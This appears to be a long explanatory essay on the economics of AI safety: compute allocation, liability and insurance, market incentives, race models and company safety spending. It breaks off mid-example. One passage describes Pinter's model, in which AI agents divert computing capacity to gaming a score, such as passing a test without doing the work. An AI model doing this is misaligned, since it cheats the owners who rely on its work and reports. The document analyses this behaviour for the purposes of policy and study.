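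Safety work is worth more when it comes early because the knowledge protects every later stage. It is also cheaper then, because the company has less compute and weaker models to withhold from customers. In the best plan Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Capability grows slowly at first, so this early period covers most of the takeoff. In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a company at full speed takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to finish. He assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months.

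At this budget, cutting capability research as well makes almost no difference. It matters much more when customers give up a larger share of their services:

| Services customers lose | Risk if customers provide all the extra compute | Risk if capability research also gives some up, and customers can later use all of it | Risk if capability research also gives some up, and customers can later use none of it |
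|---|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Customers find each further unit of compute harder to give up, so a society that wants much lower risk eventually has to accept some delay. Even then, the plans in the table delay any given level of capability by at most about five months, and they slow capability research mostly at the start of the takeoff.

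A small amount of research can therefore be a better way to gain safety than delay, provided that safety research works as well as Gan assumes. That assumption is generous. Moving a tenth of one company's compute to safety research for a year and a half removes more than a third of the hazard even without good timing, whereas in Jones's main example, spending a full year's GDP removes a quarter of a much smaller risk. Neither figure was measured. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would add more state risk than the extra learning removed. Taking compute from customers would then reduce the hazard more than taking it from capability research. If nobody learned anything during a delay, the delay would only prolong the danger.

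### Should the safety work come early or late?

Gan's advice to do safety work early appears to conflict with Bostrom's support for a brief pause before full deployment. They differ largely over when researchers learn fastest. Gan's main case assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety work on a weak model as on a strong one, and that the lessons still apply to later models. If some dangers appear only in very capable systems, early research may miss them, and it becomes more attractive to pause when the nearly finished system is available to study.

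Gan calculates that the productivity of safety research would have to rise more than threefold over the takeoff before a company should ever increase safety research relative to the compute it gives customers. That could easily happen if stronger AI models did much of the safety research, since Gan assumes a tenfold rise for capability research. But relying on such models for safety work is risky if nobody can yet tell whether they are trustworthy.

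Most of the results also assume that the danger ends with the takeoff, because an AI still under control could help control its successors. In one test where the danger continues after the takeoff, a constant plan that reduces customers' services by 11.5% leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. Front-loaded research or a short pause would then be worth far less, because people would have to keep paying for safety indefinitely.

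Safety research can speed up capabilities too. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research works and finds that this spillover does the most harm to a plan that a regulator fixes in advance. In the versions without spillover, a fixed plan comes within about 0.3 percentage points of the best plan of the same type. With spillover, the gap is 5.9 points in the main case where customers can use all the freed compute.

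Gan's papers are recent preprints, and he used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra and write the simulation code. His plans are the best he found among simple ones and may not be the best possible. He also models a single company whose rivals don't react, and he represents the risk that one of them overtakes it with a 12-month limit on delay.

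## How much safety would a company buy for its own sake?

Gan works out how an AI company could best use its computing power to protect everyone, but managers normally answer to a company's owners. The chemical plant's owner spends $2.2 million a year on safety, less than the social optimum of $4.6 million, because the neighbours' families have no claim on the company if their relatives die. Liability law can give them a claim, and if a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, the best choice for its owners is also the social optimum.

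### How liability changes the owner's choice

Under strict liability, a company pays for whatever harm its activity causes, however careful it was. The plant's owner then minimises

x + p(x) · 1,000,

in millions of dollars, which is exactly the total that society wants to minimise. The owner spends $4.6 million without needing any concern for the neighbours.

Under the other main rule, negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. The US judge Learned Hand put the test for carelessness into algebra in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Someone is negligent, according to the Hand rule, if they leave out a precaution for which

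B < PL,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss. Economists apply the test to each further unit of precaution, which turns it into the marginal rule.

A court that knew p(x) would therefore expect the plant's owner to spend $4.6 million on safety. An owner who did so would owe the neighbours nothing after an accident, and the year's safety spending and expected damage to the plant would total $5.2 million. An owner who spent less would owe compensation for all 70 deaths, and the total, including expected compensation, would be at least $6.6 million.

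Strict liability and negligence produce the same precautions, but under negligence the neighbours still bear $1.4 million a year of expected harm. This affects whether the owner builds a second, identical plant. Suppose the new plant would earn $6 million a year before safety spending and accidents. Under negligence it would cost the owner $5.2 million a year, so the owner would build it, even though the neighbours' expected harm brings the total cost to $6.6 million, more than the plant earns. Under strict liability the owner would bear the full cost and would not build it. Similarly, a court can ask whether an AI developer tested a model properly, but it is less likely to ask whether the developer should have trained the model at all.

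Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because the court has to measure the harm but doesn't have to know p(x), which helps when nobody has measured a technology's accident curve. However, victims still have to find out who harmed them and prove it. If the families could do this only half the time, the owner would count their $700 million loss as $350 million and spend $3.7 million on safety instead of $4.6 million. Victims of AI systems may often have this problem, since a developer can take months to disclose a break-in, as Google did.

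### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it owns. It is judgment-proof if it lacks the money to pay what a court orders. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the consequences of this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose the plant's owner borrowed $200 million of the $300 million it cost and has only $100 million at stake. After an accident, the company goes bankrupt, the lenders lose their $200 million, and the families get nothing. The owner now minimises x + p(x) · 100. The first dollar of safety spending saves the owner

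0.5 × 2% × 100 = 1

dollar of expected loss, and every later dollar saves less. The owner's best budget is therefore zero. The yearly risk stays at 2%, and expected harm is $20 million a year. Lenders could make precautions a condition of the loan, but even if they and the owner acted together, they would have only $300 million to lose and would stop at $2.2 million.

If the owner has other assets too, and could lose A million dollars in all, the best budget under strict liability is 2 ln(A/100) million dollars, up to the full loss of $1 billion. Negligence works somewhat differently:

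| What the owner can lose | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| $200 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| $500 million | $3.2 million | $4.6 million |
| $1 billion | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |

An owner with $500 million at stake who meets the negligence standard owes the families nothing, which is just enough reward to make the full $4.6 million worth spending. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule can keep a company careful even when it could not pay for the whole loss. But the court must know what the right precautions are, and the rule stops working once the company has too little to lose.

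The gap widens as the possible disaster grows. If an accident at the plant could do $1 trillion of harm, the social optimum would be about $18.4 million a year, but an owner with $1 billion to lose would still spend $4.6 million. AI developers are much richer than this owner, but the disasters they warn about are larger too. At a VSL of $10 million, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of that, and probably far less, because most of its value lies in future profits that the disaster would wipe out.

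Nobody could sue the company after an extinction. Its managers and staff would die too, and that may deter them more than any lawsuit. But if they count only their own lives, they leave out nearly all of the eight billion people at risk.

### Can insurance or larger penalties repair it?

A government could require the plant's owner to insure against the full $1 billion loss. If the insurer can inspect the plant and charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $20 million a year without precautions and $2 million with $4.6 million of safety spending. Every reduction in expected harm lowers the premium by the same amount, so the owner again has a reason to choose the optimal level of safety spending.

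An owner with only $100 million to lose would not buy this policy voluntarily. Premiums and precautions would cost at least $6.6 million a year, while the owner's expected loss without either is only $2 million. The insurance therefore has to be compulsory, and premiums have to be lower for owners who take precautions. If the insurer can't observe precautions and charges everyone the same, the owner saves nothing by being careful, and insurance makes the problem worse.

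The United States has required nuclear operators to carry accident cover since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor site now has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident caused more damage than that, all the operators would have to contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants, and AI developers might also watch each other if they shared one another's losses. But the nuclear operators' liability stops at that total, so the law gives them no financial reason to care whether an accident does $20 billion of harm or $200 billion.

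AI is also harder to insure than a car or a factory. Insurers have few past claims to estimate p(x) from. They normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of companies in the same week. An insurer that sold too much of this cover could itself become judgment-proof.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different fix in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so he would have courts charge companies for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals that they took it. Suppose that, on average, one catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm occurs for every 1,000 accidents of the same kind that a developer could afford to pay for. A court would add $1 billion in punitive damages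 to the award for each smaller accident, so that on average the developer would pay for the catastrophe in advance, while it still had the money.

This would probably make developers more careful about dangers that show up in small accidents first. But the court would need to know the ratio of one in 1,000, and the penalty changes in proportion to it. The scheme also does nothing about a danger that gives no warning. And a developer that might owe an extra billion dollars for a minor break-in has a strong reason to keep it secret, even though other developers and regulators learn from such incidents. So the proposal would also need a duty to report them and inspectors who could check.

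A regulator could instead order the right precautions, or charge the company p(x)L every year whether or not there is an accident. Either approach works on companies that couldn't pay for a disaster. But both require the regulator to know p(x), and the main attraction of strict liability was that the regulator didn't have to. Courts can deal well with AI harms like the break-ins of 2026, which have identifiable victims and losses that large companies can pay. They can do little about a catastrophe, because the law has to act before it happens and with poor information.

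### Do customers make companies buy safety?

A company can also lose money without being sued, if its product embarrasses or harms the people who use it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to one AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, such as giving a customer bad legal advice. The developer can train the model to make fewer mistakes, which helps every agency, and each agency can pay for further training that helps only itself.

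For two agencies, the number of bookings that agency 1 sells to each customer in equilibrium is

q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂)/(4 − γ²),

and its profit is proportional to q₁². Here c₁ and c₂ are the agencies' costs per booking, including the cost of accidents. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how readily customers switch between the agencies. If agency 1 makes its chatbot safer, c₁ falls, so it sells more and agency 2 sells less. When the agencies start out alike, agency 2 loses γ/2 dollars for each dollar that agency 1 gains. With γ at 0.8, that is 40 cents.

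Agency 1 counts the full dollar when it decides how much safety to buy, although the industry as a whole gains only 60 cents. Tsoy finds that competition therefore generally leads such companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Because that level reflects only profits, companies could exceed it and still fall short of the social optimum.

The developer has weaker incentives. It chooses how much safety training to do before it negotiates its fees, and the agencies keep part of the value that the training creates. As a simplified example, if the developer captured half of that value, it would stop training when the last dollar created $2 of benefit. In the model, it may therefore underinvest, even though its training protects every agency. A legal safety minimum raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer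 out of the market.

Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, is less confident about competition. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, companies hand their computing capacity to AI agents whose objectives differ from their owners'. An agent's objective includes the company's profit, but also a score for something the owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without doing the work. The agent uses an amount a of its capacity for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to the score. It diverts capacity until

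m · Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

On the left side, Π′(a) is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and m is the share of profit the company can expect to keep. The right side is the amount one more unit of diversion adds to the score, where ψ and b₀ are constants.

Market prices limit the diversion. When agents do less useful work, companies need fewer employees to work alongside them, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so Π′(a) rises and the agents have less reason to divert more.

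But diversion also raises q, the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. The loss would reduce output but not the score, so a higher q makes useful work less attractive relative to diversion. If the loss would destroy half of output, then m = 1 − q/2, and a rise in q from 2% to 40% lowers m from 99% to 80%. Before prices adjust, b₀ + b then has to rise by about 24% to balance the equation again, and the extra diversion raises q further.

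The economy can therefore have more than one equilibrium with the same technology and companies. In one, agents divert little, the risk is low, and useful work pays well. In another, they divert a lot, which makes the risk so high that useful work pays too little to change their behaviour.

In the version with one industry, companies also install too much AI capacity, because each treats q as something it can't affect. People would be better off if all the companies cut capacity slightly. With two industries, companies can instead install too little, because more AI in one industry can raise the price of the other's product and so draw the other's agents back to useful work. Paying for more checks on the agents doesn't automatically help, because when every company does it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. Pinter finds that moving some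 money from AI capacity to checking can still make people better off.

Pinter asked several AI models to suggest realistic numbers for the one-industry version. Their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence that markets keep AI under control, since the numbers are the models' guesses about an economy that doesn't exist yet, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

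The two papers differ mainly in who bears the loss. In Tsoy's model, which leaves out catastrophes, accidents hurt the company that uses the AI, and extra training reliably makes them rarer, so a developer with safer AI gains customers. In Pinter's model, each developer's AI adds to a danger that all of them share, and a developer that prevents some of it gets almost none of the benefit. Both models can apply to the same developer. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult them or invent a refund policy, but they have much less reason to pay extra for one that won't break into someone else's computers. A developer's success at protecting its customers is therefore poor evidence that it is spending enough on protecting everyone else.

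### What companies buy now

Developers have begun to publish some figures. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

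Reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* all give it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all research compute used in AI-driven research, whether or not that research concerns safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The 6% figure is the better one to use, though it is an estimate for one week.

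Anthropic's 6% is lower than the share in Gan's model, where a company at full speed gives safety about 9% of its research compute. But Anthropic may not be giving safety a smaller share, because when compute served safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. If another 5% of research compute fell into that category, counting it as safety would raise Anthropic's share to 11%.

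Any such share depends on which work is counted as safety rather than capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define capability work for a possible law that would limit the compute used for it. They conclude that no definition can perfectly separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. They would rather count too much as capability work than too little, partly because companies would have a reason to relabel their projects. A company that publishes its safety share has the same reason to label capability work as safety.

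OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A job that took 100 units of compute would now take 120, so monitoring would use about 17% of the total. Monitoring models while they work is a separate activity from researching how to make them safe, so this figure doesn't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

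These percentages can't be compared directly with the shares of GDP in Jones's model. A rough conversion shows why. Lashkari puts all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Suppose they account for half of that 1%, spend half of their compute on research, and give 6% of the research compute to safety. Safety compute would then cost

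1% × ½ × ½ × 6% = 0.015% of GDP,

or nearly $5 billion a year. That is about a twentieth of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify, but each of the four numbers could be badly wrong, and the first two mix American with worldwide figures.

The result also counts only compute, so it leaves out salaries, lost sales and delays. Anthropic points out that some safety research needs skilled people more than computers. On the other hand, Jones's budget covers only lowering the risk of extinction, while a developer's safety compute may also go towards preventing rude answers or fraud.

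### What a delay costs the company

Developers have also accepted delays for the sake of safety. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. By November, OpenAI required stronger evidence that a model was behaving well at each stage of training, and it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that this slows its releases.

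On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

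The cost of a six-week delay depends on whether it also delays the next model. Suppose the new model would earn an extra $2 billion a month for a year before its successor replaced it. If the successor still arrives on its original date, the company loses six weeks of those earnings, or about $3 billion. If the successor is also six weeks late, the company earns the same $24 billion six weeks later, which costs it only about $80 million at an annual discount rate of 3%. The second case assumes that customers wait. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so customers may soon have another model to switch to.

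Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss, but one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public only 11 days earlier. Investors were also reacting to an essay in which Amodei called for regulation of the whole industry, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own the same day. A company loses much less from a delay if its rivals slow down too.

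## How does a race between developers change the amount of safety?

A company's best choice about safety depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are level, and each will be worth $100 billion if both take care. Cutting safety work gets a model out sooner. If only one company does it, that company will be worth $150 billion and the other $50 billion. But each company that cuts safety also creates a separate 10% chance of a disaster that makes both worthless. On average, in billions of dollars, the companies will be worth:

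| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A 100, B 100 | A 45, B 135 |
| A cuts safety | A 135, B 45 | A 81, B 81 |

If B takes care, A does better by cutting safety ($135 billion versus $100 billion). If B cuts safety, A still does better by cutting ($81 billion versus $45 billion). B faces the same choice, so both cut safety. The chance of disaster is then 19%, and each company is worth $19 billion less on average than if both had taken care. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. This situation is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones sees in the AI industry.

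The game changes if each company that cuts safety creates a 40% chance of disaster:

| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A 100, B 100 | A 30, B 90 |
| A cuts safety | A 90, B 30 | A 36, B 36 |

If B takes care, A now prefers to take care too, because 100 is more than 90. Both taking care is therefore an equilibrium. But if B cuts safety, A prefers to cut it as well, because 36 is more than 30, so both cutting safety is also an equilibrium. A should take care only if it thinks B is at least 37.5% likely to do the same.

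Each reckless company creates a chance d of disaster. Mutual caution is an equilibrium if 150(1 − d) is at most 100, which means d is at least one third. Mutual recklessness is an equilibrium if 100(1 − d)² is at least 50(1 − d), which means d is at most one half. If d is above one half, each company takes care whatever the other does.

### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an early, widely cited model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

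A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s · e. It also adds ε to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

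s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose full safety if this is more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier.

Information makes the race more dangerous. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
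| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts safety if it sees a rival close behind. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk. If enmity (e) is one half, five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a 20% chance of disaster instead of 60%. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it slightly when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team.

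Merging teams would therefore usually help. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the AI they build is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation, limits on resources, or a cautious public competitor can improve welfare in some environments in the model.

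### When rivals can slow down together

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so no team can reward a rival for being careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability A is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. It represents how much capability safety research and institutions can handle. If the leading firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. If it is above, both firms face a hazard rate λ of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit is proportional to

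e^(αA − βB),

where B is its rival's capability. Progress by the firm raises its profit at rate α, and progress by the rival lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace themselves at speed g, they stay safe and their profits grow at g(α − β) a year. If both race, profits grow at α − β a year, but the firms face the hazard λ. With a discount rate r, the values of pacing and racing, in years of current profit, are

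1/(r − g(α − β)) and 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β).

The discount rate cancels, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2 a year, the hazard must be at least 10% a year for pacing to be worthwhile. The formula uses a constant hazard, λ. If the danger grows as firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

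Below this cutoff, neither firm can persuade the other to keep pacing. A firm that races stays at least level with its rival, whatever the rival does, so it earns at least what it would if both raced. When that is more than it would earn if both paced, either firm would start racing.

A second cutoff determines whether racing can also last. Suppose a firm is exactly at the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the firm slows to speed g for a month, it gives up (1 − g)/12 units of capability, which lowers its later profits by a fraction α(1 − g)/12, but it also avoids a hazard of λ/12. Slowing is therefore worthwhile if λ is above (1 − g)α, even though the rival never slows.

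With α at 0.5, β at 0.3 and a discount rate of 25%, the results are:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which can last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 years of profit | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 6.7 | Either |
| 30% | 2.9 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

The discount rate in this model must be above 20%, because otherwise the value of growing profits would be infinite. Earlier examples used 3%, but the discount rate doesn't affect either cutoff when the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, more patient firms are more willing to pace, because they care more about the greater danger later in the race.

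In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing but may still race, because slowing down is worthwhile only if the other responds. Pacing requires less sacrifice when safety progress, g, is faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 10% and 25% to 4% and 10%. But the model treats g as fixed, so neither firm can raise it by funding more safety research.

The firms also have to slow down early enough, because once they are above the threshold, pausing stops their profits from growing and doesn't end the danger until safety catches up. At a hazard of 12%, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up in less than about seven months. Otherwise they would keep racing, even though they would have paced themselves if they had started at the threshold.

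### When rivals can't see each other's progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. If the delay is L years, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up.

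In the example with a 12% hazard, pacing can last only if the delay is less than about 11 months. This limit depends on how much business the firms take from each other. If α were 0.3 and β were 0.1, joint progress would be worth the same as before, but a lead would be worth less, and pacing could last with a delay of up to a little over three years. Above the second cutoff, pacing can last whatever the delay, because even secret racing isn't worth the danger.

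This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. The results differ because when each team chooses only once, seeing a close rival is only a reason to take more risk, whereas firms that can respond over time can use the information to make their caution depend on their rival's. AI companies release models repeatedly and can change their plans, so a race with repeated choices seems closer to the current industry. A race with a single choice could become more realistic near the end, when a company expects one last advance to settle who wins.

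An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal models could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest Model Evaluation and Threat Research for this role and conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment. Rivals could respond only if they learned what the evaluator found.

### The prize and the shared danger

A company has two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would want. It may win customers from its rivals, and the rivals bear part of the danger it creates. Gan estimates how much each reason contributes, using the takeoff model from his work on research and delay.

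In his main case, three companies each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to capability research. They compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning against a given rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three.

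Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a company because of discounting, and another 2.5% because of its better odds of winning the prize. But if it delays alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three companies would remove by delaying together. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard by at least

3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

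A rule that sets the same research share for all three companies doesn't change any company's odds of winning. Under such a rule, the companies would together accept another month's delay if it lowered the hazard by as little as 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
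| Companies race, but a head start doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Companies race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule lowers the risk by about 69 percentage points. Removing the advantage of a head start lowers it by about 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But if each company already counts all the danger it creates, removing that advantage lowers the risk by only 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the contest for the prize and the shared danger multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the reduction and the shared danger explains the rest. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44%.

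These shares are less informative than they look because the 18 months and 75% are scenario inputs, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose the 50% research share he assumed. Discounting and the shared danger alone would explain a hurdle of 0.75%, so the contest must account for the other 7.5%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes the assumed 50% share an equilibrium.

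The common rule also isn't a social optimum, because it maximises the companies' joint value and leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. A research share of 0.06% is not a complete halt, because computing power keeps doubling in the model. By the end of 69 months, that share would be more computing power than a company had in total at the start.

Like most of the models, this one predicts more danger when there are more rivals. Two companies would put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% risk. Four or five would put in all the compute that safety work doesn't need and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that, at any given research share, the industry's total danger is the same however many companies there are. If each extra company adds its own danger instead, companies may do less research, but the total risk still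 rises in the cases tested, which go up to five companies.

A company like Anthropic can lower the risk somewhat by delaying a training run on its own, but most of the benefit depends on whether its rivals slow down too. If one of the three companies adopts the 0.06% share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

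Complete openness would work much better in the model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all of them equally. They would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Actual open releases come late and leave some research private, which lets a company keep part of its head start. They also help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

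### What the White House Accord does to the race

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. Each also promised to hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

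The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. It could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If all three companies in his model raised the share of compute they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The companies would offset part of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would fall to 4.1%.

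The model can't show how well the audits would work. Outside auditors could also help by revealing whether a rival is secretly speeding up, which the model doesn't capture. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

At the signing, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Companies that believe this will race harder. In Gan's model, doubling how much a head start counts raises the risk from 75% to 81%, while halving it lowers the risk to 49%.

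### Do people behave this way?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. Participants raced in pairs, each choosing Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a participant forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave them a higher immediate payoff. But Unsafe choices raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. This risk was highest for someone who always chose Unsafe, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

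The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A separate test of each person's attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people responded to their opponent. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. This fits the idea that developers' caution depends on what they see rivals do.

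The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% in one of the two full statistical models, which was barely significant (p = 0.048), and by about 21% in the other, which was not significant. But when a participant had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

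The experiment also leaves out the shared risk that makes an AI race unusual. A participant's Unsafe choices endangered only that participant, so the experiment can't show whether people would avoid Unsafe choices that risked a disaster for both players.

### Can fear of disaster stop a race?

Some economists think a shared danger wouldn't restrain rivals at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who each decide when to deploy a powerful AI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both players whoever causes it.

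A simplified version shows the argument. Suppose a rival is about to deploy an AI that has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A player who gets there first with an equally dangerous AI wins $100 billion if it works, and a disaster costs each player $1 trillion. Deploying first is worth, in billions of dollars,

80% × 100 − 20% × 1,000 = −120.

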